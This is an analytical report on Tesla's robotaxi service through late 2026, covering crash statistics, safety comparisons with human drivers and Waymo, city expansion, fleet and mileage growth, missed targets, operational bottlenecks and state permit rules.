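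For a long time, outsiders could not tell who was to blame for any of these crashes. Tesla asked NHTSA to redact every description as "confidential business information", while Waymo and three other companies published detailed accounts, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Readers couldn't know, for example, whether a robotaxi had hit the cyclist or the cyclist had ridden into a stationary car. Tesla may have had commercial reasons for the redactions, but it also withheld evidence that could have cleared its software. Descriptions of Tesla's crashes have since become public.

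Fortune (2026) calculated that the robotaxis had crashed about once every 57,000 miles, based on 14 crashes and an estimated 800,000 paid miles. In *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, Grzelewski (2026) called this nearly four times the human rate. EVXL compared it with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which would make it almost nine times the human rate.

Four times is the fairer figure, because people don't call the police after most minor crashes. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Tesla cites these figures in its own safety methodology. If about 70% of police-reported crashes involve only property damage, including unreported crashes gives human drivers roughly one crash every 230,000 miles.

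Even four times is probably too high. Most crashes involve two drivers, but the national figure counts each crash only once. The estimate of 800,000 miles also leaves out the driving between paid trips. After those corrections, the robotaxis might have crashed about twice as often as human drivers, or somewhat less, which is still disappointing for cars with an employee on board to prevent crashes.

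Elluswamy's April claim of "zero incidents" was a false answer to the question he was asked. A shareholder had asked him about "the recent NHTSA incident filings" and about removing the safety driver, and those filings described crashes with monitors aboard. The most generous reading is that he and Musk meant only the driverless cars, and Musk did mention "Unsupervised FSD" in one version of his claim.

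The driverless record was also very short. Earlier in the year, Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* found just one car running without a monitor.

### Driverless crashes since May

Tesla's first driverless crash reports date from May 2026, the month after the call. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 24 of them by the end of September. Motorhead is a newsletter highly critical of Tesla, but its counts come from NHTSA's files and match Basenor's for injuries up to that point.

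| Robotaxi trips | Crash reports, July 2025 to September 2026 | Crashes with an injury | Crashes with a hospital visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a monitor | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Driverless | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 3 | 2 |

The driverless injury appears to be from a crash in Dallas in September. A Model Y with two riders was going straight near roadworks when it drove over a pothole at about 29 mph. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reports that one rider later said they had sought medical care, and that Tesla filed the crash as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The injury was mild and the only evidence for it is the rider's own account, but anyone who repeats Musk's April claim about the driverless cars now has to explain why this crash doesn't count.

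According to Compton, Elluswamy said in July that the incidents Tesla reported involved other road users hitting its stationary cars. Tesla's filings for the preceding month support his claim. *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) described two crashes between mid-June and mid-July, and in both, a human driver hit a stationary Tesla with no passengers. It would be unreasonable to blame the software for those crashes.

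In other crashes, Tesla was at fault but a person was driving. Motorhead found five in which a remote operator, an employee controlling the car from elsewhere, was steering. In four of them, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took over. Three of the five happened after Tesla began driverless rides in January. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous &amp; Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had formally classified one as a remote-operator collision.

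Motorhead found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Waymo's staff can send guidance to a car that can't work out how to proceed, but the car still drives itself. A remote driver sees the road through cameras and a mobile connection, with a slight delay, so Tesla has added a source of crashes that its main competitor avoids. Crash reports alone can't show how dangerous remote driving is, because they leave out the times operators take over without hitting anything.

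Whether the software or an employee hit the pole makes little difference to passengers, but it matters a good deal for judging Unsupervised FSD. A crash under remote control shows that the software got stuck and an employee then drove into something.

Driverless robotaxis had fewer reported crashes per mile in September than in the preceding months. Motorhead also argued that they were becoming less safe, because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the cars were also driving far more. They had passed a million driverless miles by 3 September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026), and had nearly two million by the end of the month. That is 18 reports in the first million miles, or one every 56,000, and six in almost a million after that, or about one every 160,000.

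If the crash rate had not changed, the chance of six or fewer of the 24 crashes falling in the second half of the mileage would have been about 1%. The improvement is probably real, unless Tesla files more September crashes late. One good month is weak evidence, but it suggests the opposite of Motorhead's headline.

### The Cybercab's first crashes

Tesla opened its Cybercab service in Austin on 3 September 2026. By mid-November, NHTSA had published reports of eight Cybercab crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and the other four involved supervised test cars in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah.

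Accounts of the injuries differ. Loynds described a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and a hospital visit, but did not say whether a test driver was on board. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno, reported that the four driverless crashes all happened at about 5 mph or less and that both injury crashes happened at higher speeds in tests with a driver. Webtekno's version fits the other evidence better, because the only driverless crash with a hospital visit that Motorhead found involved a Model Y in Dallas, not Austin.

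The driverless Cybercab crashes were mostly trivial. Loynds mentioned one car that hit a pothole at 5 mph, one that another vehicle struck in a car park, and one that crossed a pavement at 3 mph and dropped off the kerb. Nobody was hurt in the last crash, but it is the most worrying because a pedestrian could have been on the pavement.

### Tesla's own safety report

Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report on 22 October 2026, covering driverless service from 22 January to 18 October. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles), according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Using police data, Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

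DoNews, a Chinese technology site, labels its summary as machine-written. The summary lists California among the states covered, although Tesla has no driverless service there. This is more likely a mistake than a sign that Tesla included its Bay Area cars, which have drivers and would make the result weaker evidence about driverless safety. The mileage suggests that Tesla left them out, because growth of almost a fifth a week would have brought the driverless total to about 3.1 million miles by 18 October.

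The Dallas pothole incident is harder to reconcile with the report. It happened during the period Tesla covered, in one of its driverless markets, and Tesla told NHTSA that it involved an injury and a hospital visit. Wording may explain the difference. *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), published by 新浪汽车, the car section of the Chinese portal Sina, reports that the service "caused" no injuries. Tesla could say that the pothole caused this one, or that it never confirmed the rider's account.

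Either explanation would make the zero less useful. If Tesla excluded crashes it thinks it didn't cause, its count would leave out a passenger hurt when another driver hit the robotaxi. Police data include people hurt in crashes that somebody else caused, so the comparison would favor Tesla. A fair comparison would count the Dallas crash, although police would probably never have heard of a passenger who felt unwell after a bump.

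The count of airbag deployments is more reliable because cars record them automatically, leaving little room for argument. According to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*, Tesla called airbag deployments a reliable proxy for severity on its safety page for FSD (Supervised), and declined to publish injury figures because it does not manually verify the outcome of each crash. But airbags don't normally open in slow crashes, and one of the July 2025 injuries happened when a car hit a fixed object at 8 mph.

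### What zero injuries can prove

A company with no injury crashes may be very safe, or may not have driven far enough to have one. Statisticians use the rule of three to separate these possibilities. Suppose injury crashes happen at random at an average rate of *r* per million miles. The chance of no injury crashes in *n* million miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* million miles without an injury crash, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* per million miles. With one injury crash, that limit rises to 4.7/*n*.

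| Driverless miles | Reached by | Upper limit per million miles, no injury crashes | Upper limit per million miles, one injury crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380,000 | July 2026 | 7.9 | Not needed |
| 2 million | End of September 2026 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 3.1 million | 18 October 2026 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The driverless cars' clean record over 380,000 miles was very weak evidence that they were safer than human drivers. Live in the Future, a small website, calculated that an average human driver would have had a 35% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The arithmetic is right if human drivers have 2.8 such crashes per million miles, a typical estimate for city driving. Tesla would have needed about 1.1 million clean miles to show that its cars had a lower crash rate.

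In early December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million miles. If there were no injury crashes in that distance, the upper limit on the injury crash rate would fall to 0.3 per million miles, which would be an outstanding result. But that figure can't be used yet, because Tesla's safety report stops at 3.1 million miles and the company has published no injury count for the rest. Kothari also points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it's unclear whether the total includes supervised rides or tests.

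### Against human drivers and Waymo

Tesla estimates that human drivers would have nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, or 2.9 per million. If that is right, its driverless cars are safer than human drivers by a convincing margin, even counting the Dallas pothole incident. An average driver would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of driving the same distance with one injury crash or none.

Tesla chose this benchmark itself, but it is close to the one Waymo uses. In one edition of its safety data, Waymo reported 544 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 663 crashes for human drivers. That edition covered less than the 220 million miles Waymo has since analysed, so its benchmark was above 3.0 injury crashes per million miles. The same calculation for airbag deployments gives at least 1.3 per million miles, almost exactly the rate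 Tesla's figures imply.

The weakness of this comparison is that it may not reflect where the cars drive. Waymo compares itself with people driving in the same areas, and much of its mileage is in dense cities such as San Francisco. Tesla's zones in Texas and Florida include quieter suburbs with wide roads, where people may crash less often. If the right human rate were half of Tesla's figure, an average driver would have about a 6% chance of matching Tesla's record with the Dallas crash included, and 1% without it. The case for Tesla would then depend on whether to count that crash, which involved a pothole.

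A national benchmark would weaken it further. Americans have about 1.7 million police-reported injury crashes a year in 3.2 trillion miles, about 0.5 per million miles. That rate is far too low for comparison with a robotaxi, because it includes long motorway journeys, counts a two-car crash only once and omits unreported crashes. But even a perfect record over 3.1 million miles would not prove that the robotaxis were safer than that rate, since an average driver would have a one in five chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash. Tesla could settle much of this by publishing its mileage by city and type of road.

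Robotaxis also have an advantage over private cars in injuries per mile, because they drive some miles empty, while a private car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. Tesla and Waymo both benefit from this, so it does not affect a comparison between them.

Waymo has far stronger evidence. Waymo (2026) reported that in more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers, and 94% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported that Waymo had raised the figure for serious or fatal injuries to 95% by September. Waymo also produces its own analysis, but it counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes its method, results for individual cities and the statistical uncertainty on its safety page.

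Those figures imply that Waymo has somewhat more than 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. A service with that rate would have at most one injury crash in 3.1 million miles about half the time. Tesla's driverless cars could therefore be as safe as Waymo's or safer, but they could also have two or three times as many injury crashes per mile.

Much less is known about serious crashes. Waymo's data suggest that human drivers have around 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles in the places it operates. An average driver would have a roughly even chance of covering 3.1 million miles without one, so we can learn almost nothing about Tesla's rate of serious crashes from its clean record over that distance. Musk's assurance in April that there had "certainly" been no fatalities is even weaker evidence of safety. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so a company would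 need some 250 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than average.

### NHTSA's investigations of FSD

Tesla's consumer software has a much longer and worse record. Tesla reported 236 crashes involving driver assistance in July 2026 alone, four of them fatal (Lambert, *Tesla's record month*, 2026). In June, NHTSA opened a special investigation after a Tesla using driver assistance hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside (Associated Press, *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, 2026).

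These crashes involved customers' cars, not robotaxis, so adding them to the robotaxi record would be misleading. Customers drive billions of miles a year with the software on all kinds of roads, some of them in older cars. They can also press the accelerator or stop paying attention when they should be supervising. A monthly crash count without mileage can't show whether the software is more dangerous than a human driver, and it is even weaker evidence about a different version of the software inside a mapped zone.

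NHTSA's defect investigations are more relevant because they focus on specific possible weaknesses. In October 2024 the agency began investigating whether FSD could handle sun glare, fog and airborne dust, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation into cars that had run red lights or entered the wrong lane while using FSD. Opening an investigation doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

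Poor visibility matters especially for robotaxis, which rely on the same kind of cameras and have no lidar as a backup. On the April call, Langan noted that Tesla had not told NHTSA when it introduced its remedy for glare or how many cars had it. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, replied that the request concerned older vehicles and that Tesla had changed its cameras some months earlier. Elluswamy added that recent software makes FSD unavailable when a camera's view is unclear.

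That is a sensible precaution in a customer's car, because the driver can take over. A robotaxi whose cameras fail mid-trip has to find a safe place to stop by itself, using whatever it can still see. NHTSA's investigation could show how often Tesla's cameras lose sight of the road, but not how well a driverless car handles those moments.

NHTSA's only investigation specifically into the Cybercab is about certification, not crashes. On the day Tesla put the car into service, the agency began to examine how the company had certified that the car met federal safety standards. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, the agency said it would consider how far Tesla had relied on its own judgment that some of the standards did not apply.

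## How far the service had spread by December 2026

Between Musk's April 2026 call and early December, Tesla's driverless service grew from three cities in one state to eight cities in two. Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* lists Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Tampa and Orlando in Florida. Musk told the shareholder meeting on 3 December that Las Vegas and Arizona would come next. Neither had opened by the following day, when *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, still put the total at eight cities.

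### Three new cities in July, two in November

Tesla launched driverless service in no new cities in May or June. In mid-June, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) counted only Austin, Dallas and Houston, and reported an industry index that placed Tesla fifth, behind Waymo and three Chinese companies. Tesla added Miami in July, according to Juurikas' *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (2026), and it announced Tampa and Orlando on 21 July. CTV News noted that all three services, like Houston's, began in quieter neighbourhoods outside the city centres.

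For the next three months Tesla added cars and expanded its territory but entered no new cities. On 3 September it put dozens of Cybercabs on Austin's streets, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). In late October it extended its Houston zone from the north-western suburbs to downtown and named San Antonio, Las Vegas, Phoenix and Jacksonville as its next markets, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla eyes San Antonio for Cybercab launch as robotaxi race heats up* (2026). The service opened in Fort Worth on 2 November and in San Antonio a week later.

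The Cybercab reached Dallas on about 19 November, and Tesla plans to introduce it in Miami on 10 December. Tesla already serves both cities with Model Ys, so these launches don't expand the service to anywhere new. Of the markets Tesla named in October, only Las Vegas and Phoenix would add a state, because Jacksonville is in Florida, where Tesla already operates. If both opened before the new year, the service would operate in four states.

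Tesla reached the low end of its October 2025 goal of eight to ten metropolitan areas when it opened in San Antonio, about ten months after the deadline. The eight driverless cities are in seven metropolitan areas, because Dallas and Fort Worth share one, and the San Francisco Bay Area is the eighth. The Bay Area counts towards the goal, which allowed staff in the cars, but it should not count as a ninth driverless city because drivers still supervise its cars.

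### Maps larger than the service

Tesla opened in San Antonio with a zone of about 274 square miles, its largest yet for a new city. *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* (Schock, 2026) reports that about a million people live inside the zone and that it is more than four times the size of Waymo's 59-square-mile zone there. Waymo has run driverless cars in the city since February and opened them to everyone in October.

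Tesla's cars don't serve everywhere within the service areas on its map, however. Koby Pierce, a Tesla fan, used an emulator to test where the app would accept a pick-up or drop-off in four Texas cities. In Austin he could book trips in only 160 of the 273 square miles on the map, or 59%. The share was 73% in Fort Worth, 74% in Houston and 78% in Dallas. Tesla often leaves out airports, railway crossings, parks and thinly populated land.

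Few people live in such places, so the gap is smaller when measured by residents. Schock reports that the service can still reach 83% of the people inside the Austin zone. Airports matter more than their population suggests because many people take taxis to them. Waymo serves San Antonio's airport, but Tesla isn't expected to, even though the airport is inside Tesla's zone.

The sharpest complaint came from Ethan McKanna, who created the fleet-counting website Robotaxi Tracker and worked at Tesla in the summer of 2026. He tried the enlarged Houston service in October. *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the app would not pick him up at a downtown spot well inside the published zone, and that it once quoted about 40 minutes for a two-block ride. McKanna said that other companies also exaggerate their maps, but that Houston's was the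 worst he had seen. He was only one rider, but his account is consistent with Pierce's finding that about a quarter of the Houston zone was unusable.

The eight zones together hold about 4.2 million people, according to DoNews' *特斯拉Robotaxi服务落地圣安东尼奥* (2026), a machine-written summary. That is about 1.2% of the US population, or 1% if the app reaches the same share of residents in every zone as it does in Austin. In July 2025, the goal was to reach 50%.

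Even so, 4.2 million people is more than the 2.4 million who would live in twelve small zones in twelve different states. Tesla could have come closer to its April target by scattering a few cars across many states. It concentrated on two states instead, which was probably better for customers.

### How many cars, and how long a wait

Reuters journalists tried the service in the weeks after the Dallas and Houston launches and found long waits and sometimes no available cars, according to CTV News.

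Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had 34 cars to cover the enlarged Houston zone in late October. *圣安东尼奥的出租车司机，怕不怕Robotaxi抢自家生意呀？* (车友歇脚处, 2026), which is also machine-written, reports that the Houston zone grew from 25 to 254 square miles, Fort Worth opened with 24 cars, Miami had five, and Austin had more than 300 Cybercabs in addition to its Model Ys.

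These numbers help explain the waits. If cars are spread evenly, the average distance to the nearest free one grows with the square root of the area per car, so making a zone ten times larger without adding cars puts the nearest free car about three times as far away. Houston had one car for every 7.5 square miles in October, while Austin had more than one per square mile even without counting its Model Ys. If the same share of cars was busy in both cities, a customer in Houston would have been about three times as far from a free car as one in Austin.

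The whole fleet has grown quickly since then. On 9 November, Schock cited Robotaxi Tracker's count of 666 driverless Teslas. By 2 December the site listed more than 1,300 cars, according to Kothari. The later total may include Bay Area cars with drivers, which would account for part of the increase. Robotaxi Tracker relies on number plates and photographs from the public, and says its counts may be far below the true totals.

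Tesla said at its shareholder meeting that more than 1,000 Cybercabs were in Texas, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). Some may not have been carrying passengers yet, but the figure suggests that the fleet's recent growth is real and mostly in Texas.

In January, Musk forecast that the fleet would double every month, which would have taken it from about 500 cars to about 500,000 by the end of November. It has grown to only 1,300, or roughly one and a half doublings.

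### Ten million miles

Mileage has grown much faster than the number of cities. The table shows total driverless miles at five dates and the weekly average between each date and the next.

| Date in 2026 | Total driverless miles | Average per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | |
| 3 September | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 30 September | About 2 million | 260,000 |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 430,000 |
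| 2 December | 10 million | 1.1 million |

The last figure may include supervised rides or tests, but 凤凰网 describes all of it as driverless and attributes it to an updated version of Tesla's robotaxi safety report. The article also repeats the claim that the service had caused no injuries.

The earlier figures make that reading plausible. The total grew by 17% to 20% a week between July and mid-October, and at 19% a week it would have reached about 9.5 million miles by 2 December. If Tesla instead included the 2.1 million paid miles that its cars had driven with staff aboard by July, at most 7.9 million miles were driverless. Even then, the driverless total could have grown by almost 16% a week since October.

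### The distance to Waymo

In October Musk said that Tesla's race with Waymo "was never a real contest". He was responding to a chart of driverless miles in Austin, where Tesla's cars had covered 438,000 miles in the week ending 18 October, 30% more than the week before. Waymo's average there was 406,000.

Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the chart compared Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's average for April to June. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so nobody outside the company knew how far its Austin cars were driving in October. Tesla may well have been ahead in Austin by then, but the chart could not prove it.

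Waymo was far ahead across the country. The table uses the latest figure for each company, so the dates differ.

| Measure | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with driverless rides | 8 (December) | 15 (August) |
| Driverless cars | 666 (November); over 1,300 (December), perhaps including cars with drivers | Over 4,000 (November) |
| Driverless miles per week | 558,000 (best week to mid-October); 1.1 million (average since) | 3.9 million (average, April to June) |
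| Total driverless miles | 10 million (early December) | 271 million (end of June) |
| Zone in San Antonio | 274 square miles | 59 square miles |

Waymo's average weekly mileage in the spring was seven times what Tesla had driven in its best week as of mid-October. Waymo drove more miles a week in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did in all its cities combined. Over the following six weeks Tesla's average rose, leaving Waymo's spring average between three and four times as high. Waymo has probably grown since the spring, so the current gap is probably larger than that. Axios put Waymo's fleet at 3,500 cars in June, and Waymo had added at least 500 more by November.

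The gap in total miles driven will take longer to close. If Waymo did no more than keep up its spring pace, it had passed 350 million miles by early December, about 35 times Tesla's total. Tesla's zone in San Antonio is much larger than Waymo's, but that doesn't guarantee more rides. On the morning Tesla launched there, Robotaxi Tracker had not yet found any Tesla robotaxis in the city.

Tesla compares better on speed. Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to cover its first 10 million autonomous miles, whereas Tesla took a little over ten months from its first driverless rides with the public. The comparison overstates Tesla's advantage, because Waymo drove those miles when the technology was much less mature, and Tesla had billions of miles of customers' driving to learn from before it started. Still, Tesla was able to expand quickly once it had driverless cars on the road.

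### Was the growth exponential?

Elluswamy's claim in July that mileage growth was "literally exponential" has held up well for driverless miles. The driverless total doubled about every four weeks for 19 weeks. If Tesla had continued at its August pace of 100,000 miles a week, it would have had only 2.3 million miles by December.

When Elluswamy spoke, however, "exponential" described only a small part of the business. Driverless rides made up about 15% of the 2.5 million miles that paying customers had travelled. Total paid miles had fallen by 36% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi Numbers Are Heading the Wrong Way* (Mitchell, 2026). Tesla didn't explain the fall, but it may have cut back rides with monitors faster than it could replace them with driverless ones.

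The driverless service has also grown very unevenly across cities. Austin supplied 438,000 of the 558,000 miles in Tesla's best October week, or 78%. The other five cities open at the time averaged 24,000 miles each. At 120 miles per car per day, that is about 29 cars per city, close to the number Lambert reported for Houston.

Musk's targets are about how widely the service is available, which mileage doesn't measure. Adding 300 cars in Austin greatly raises mileage without bringing the service to anyone in Ohio. Since April, mileage has doubled several times, while the number of states has doubled once. Fast growth in one city is good evidence that Tesla can run many driverless cars at once and that its software can handle the roads there. It is much weaker evidence that the software "works anywhere", particularly as none of the eight cities has snowy winters.

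San Antonio is the best evidence that expansion is getting easier. Tesla opened there a week after Fort Worth, with a zone about eleven times as large as Houston's original one. If it can do the same in Las Vegas and Phoenix, critics will have a harder time dismissing the growth as specific to Austin. So far Tesla has done this only in Texas, where it already operated in four cities.

Mileage can't keep doubling every four weeks for long, either. At that rate, Tesla would match Waymo's spring average of 3.9 million miles a week around the new year. Tesla's cars seem to drive about 150 miles a day each, close to Waymo's figure, so Tesla has limited room to increase the mileage per car. To match Waymo's average, it would need about 3,700 cars, nearly three times as many as Robotaxi Tracker listed on 2 December. Growth now depends mainly on how quickly Tesla can build Cybercabs and find passengers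 for them.

### Targets and results

Tesla's deadline for offering driverless service in a dozen or so states is 31 December 2026. As of early December it operates in two, and it would have to open in about ten more in under four weeks to meet the target. It has named only two of those, so it will almost certainly fall far short.

Tesla could also have met the target with customers' own cars, because Musk had spoken of Unsupervised FSD *or* Robotaxi. That route looks no more likely, because V15 still needs a driver's attention and Tesla now promises the unsupervised version for 2027.

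On 16 November Musk wrote on X that customers might be able to start adding their cars to the Robotaxi network in December, "if things go well". A few weeks earlier, Elluswamy had said the first customer cars would join in roughly the second quarter of 2027. Schock notes that Tesla has neither reconciled the two dates nor published any terms. Tesla could run a small trial in December and still launch more widely in the spring, but a trial inside the existing zones would not extend the service to any new states.

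Musk said at the shareholder meeting that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs in December, to customers it had invited to buy at $29,990. According to 凤凰网, owners will be able to use them only within zones Tesla sets. They will also have to pay $299 a month for the software, according to Kothari. In October, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) argued that buyers wouldn't be able to use the car at all.

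Dow's criticism may prove too harsh, but Musk acknowledged a serious gap: Tesla's staff can move stuck Cybercabs remotely, but the software that would let owners do so isn't finished. The car has no steering wheel, so without that software an owner couldn't move one that stopped in the wrong place. A handful of sales would give Tesla its first customers who own driverless cars, but would fall short of the release Musk guessed at in April.

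The table sets the main targets since July 2025 against what Tesla had achieved by early December 2026.

| Target, and when Musk or Tesla set it | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rides for half the US population (July 2025) | 31 December 2025 | Missed; zones held about 1% of the population a year later |
| Eight to ten metropolitan areas, with staff allowed in the cars (October 2025) | 31 December 2025 | Missed; two at the deadline, eight by November 2026 |
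| No monitors in large parts of Austin (October 2025) | 31 December 2025 | Missed; a few driverless cars began public rides on 22 January 2026 |
| Seven more metropolitan areas (January 2026) | 30 June 2026 | Missed; two on time, three in July, Phoenix and Las Vegas still to open |
| A quarter to half of the United States (January 2026) | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due; two states and about 1% of the population |
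| Dozens of major cities, even without a federal law (January 2026) | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due; eight cities |
| A fleet that doubles every month (January 2026) | None | Fleet grew about two and a half times in ten months |
| Driverless service in a dozen or so states (April 2026) | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due; two states |
| Unsupervised FSD in customers' cars, "probably in the fourth quarter" (April 2026) | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due; drivers must still supervise, and Tesla now plans it for 2027 |

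## What has held expansion back: software, operations or permits

On the July 2026 earnings call, Tesla's executives gave several reasons why the robotaxi fleet still numbered in the dozens. Musk said pursuing ever higher reliability was "the only thing really constraining our growth". Elluswamy said Tesla was spreading its cars over several cities to prove that the software was general. Taneja cited problems in both operations and software. Lars Moravy, the head of vehicle engineering, said that regulation differs "city by city", as CTV News reported.

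These explanations could all be partly true, but they have different implications for future expansion. Tesla can fix a software problem everywhere with one update, but it has to build depots and hire staff in each new city, and regulators decide whether it gets a permit.

Tesla had enough cars to expand its robotaxi service. It produced 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏, or about 210 an hour. Its robotaxis in July were Model Ys, which it already mass-produces, so a few dozen of them amounted to less than half an hour's output.

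### Cars that get stuck

Musk was more specific in April, when he said that much of what limited wider deployment was "actually not safety issues but convenience issues", because a car programmed for maximum safety "gets paranoid and gets stuck". In Alvarez's transcript, he describes robotaxis that were scared to cross railway lines, waited at a red light that never changed, or endlessly circled the block to retry a turn into a road closed for construction. In Austin, a dozen or more queued in a left-turn lane behind a bus that a Waymo had hit, waiting for it to move.

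Earlier on the same call, he had named rigorous validation as the limiting factor. The two statements fit together because freezing is partly a result of caution. At a railway crossing, the software has to judge from imperfect images whether a train is coming. If engineers make it wait whenever there is the slightest doubt, it will seldom drive in front of a train but will often stop for nothing. Making it less cautious would reduce the needless stops but increase the risk of a collision. Only better perception reduces both kinds of mistake.

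Small error rates become a serious problem in a large fleet. Suppose the software wrongly detects a train at one in every 500 clear crossings. A car that crosses railway lines four times a day would freeze about once every four months, but a fleet of 1,000 such cars would have eight freezes a day. The software could have a good injury record and still be unfit for a large service, because collision counts don't include these freezes.

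Some of these failures are more serious than "convenience" suggests. A car that stops in a junction can block an ambulance or get hit from behind, and one that stops on railway tracks risks a deadly collision with a train. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars getting in its crews' way. Elluswamy defended Tesla's crash record in July by saying that other road users had hit its stationary cars. Those drivers may well have been to blame, but a robotaxi that stops where a person would have kept going gives them more chances to hit it. To judge the software fairly, outsiders would need to know why each car had stopped.

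Tesla may also have the opposite problem. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition that accuses the robotaxis of driving too fast near schools. The petitioner provided three links to videos, and the agency listed no crashes or injuries. The agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition, but opening a review does not establish that the complaint is true. If the complaint is true, the speeding would be an ordinary safety fault that depends on local signs and school hours.

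### Who moves a stuck car

When a driverless car can't continue, Tesla's staff help it remotely. This matters more for the Cybercab than for the Model Y because nobody can climb into a Cybercab and drive it away. According to Tesla's rescue sheet for the Cybercab, uniformed emergency crews who need to move the car briefly to a safer place must request control from Robotaxi Support. A fire crew blocked by a Cybercab would have to make that request before moving it.

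Remote staff also need a data connection to help a stuck car. Musk said in April that a Tesla can drive safely with no mobile signal or Wi-Fi. In July he said Tesla was adding Starlink, the satellite internet service from his company SpaceX, to the Cybercab so that robotaxis would not get stuck in places without mobile coverage.

The average workload looks manageable. If each car needed ten minutes of help every 1,000 miles, a fleet of 1,300 cars each driving 150 miles a day would generate 195 calls a day, or about 33 hours of work. But many calls could come at once because all the cars run similar software. A blocked road that confuses one car will probably confuse the next, as happened in the Austin turn lane.

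Waymo had this problem on a larger scale in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. Its cars could treat a junction whose lights were out as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked staff for confirmation, and the requests piled up. Cars stopped in the streets, and Waymo suspended the service. To avoid such a backlog, a company needs either many spare staff or software that rarely asks for help. This operational problem is therefore partly a software problem.

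Depots are a more purely operational limit, because somebody has to charge, clean and inspect a car that has no driver. When a shareholder asked in December about owning a Cybercab, Musk warned that "the taxi life is a hard life" because of what some passengers do in the cars, Modern Robotics & A.I. reported. Trips to the depot also use up mileage without earning a fare. In a square zone the size of Houston's, with one depot at its centre, a car at the middle of an edge would be about eight miles away, and a return trip would take about a tenth of its daily mileage.

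Tesla is still learning to run a robotaxi business. In October, Moravy said that all the Cybercabs Tesla was building in Texas were going into its own fleet, and that it would learn about delivery, ownership and fleet management from its first few sales, as quoted by Dow. Elluswamy said customers' cars would have to connect to Tesla's geofence and fleet-management systems before they could join the service, according to 苏. Using private cars would give Tesla more vehicles, but it would still have to manage them.

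### What five states require

The federal government regulates how companies build cars, while states decide who or what may drive them and who may charge for rides. The five states Tesla named in its plans have very different rules.

| State | Main steps before paid driverless rides | Tesla's position |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | State authorisation and a ride-hailing licence | Driverless rides in five cities |
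| Florida | Insurance and technical requirements, but no special state permit | Driverless rides in three cities |
| Arizona | Declarations to the state, a plan for police and a ride-hailing permit | Ride-hailing permit since November 2025, but no service yet |
| Nevada | Certification to the motor vehicle department and a passenger permit | Cleared for testing in September 2025, but no service yet |
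| California | A series of driving permits and separate permission to carry passengers | Permit to test with a driver; no application for driverless permits as of April 2026 |

Texas has allowed cars with nobody inside since 2017, but companies have needed special authorisation only since the spring of 2026, under a 2025 law called Senate Bill 2807. To get it, a company must declare that its cars can obey traffic law, record data and stop safely if the driving system fails, and that they meet federal safety standards or have an exemption. It must also give the state a plan for emergency crews. The state relies on these declarations and does not test how the cars drive, but it can suspend a company whose cars endanger the public. A company also needs a ride-hailing licence to sell rides through an app, which Tesla obtained in August 2025.

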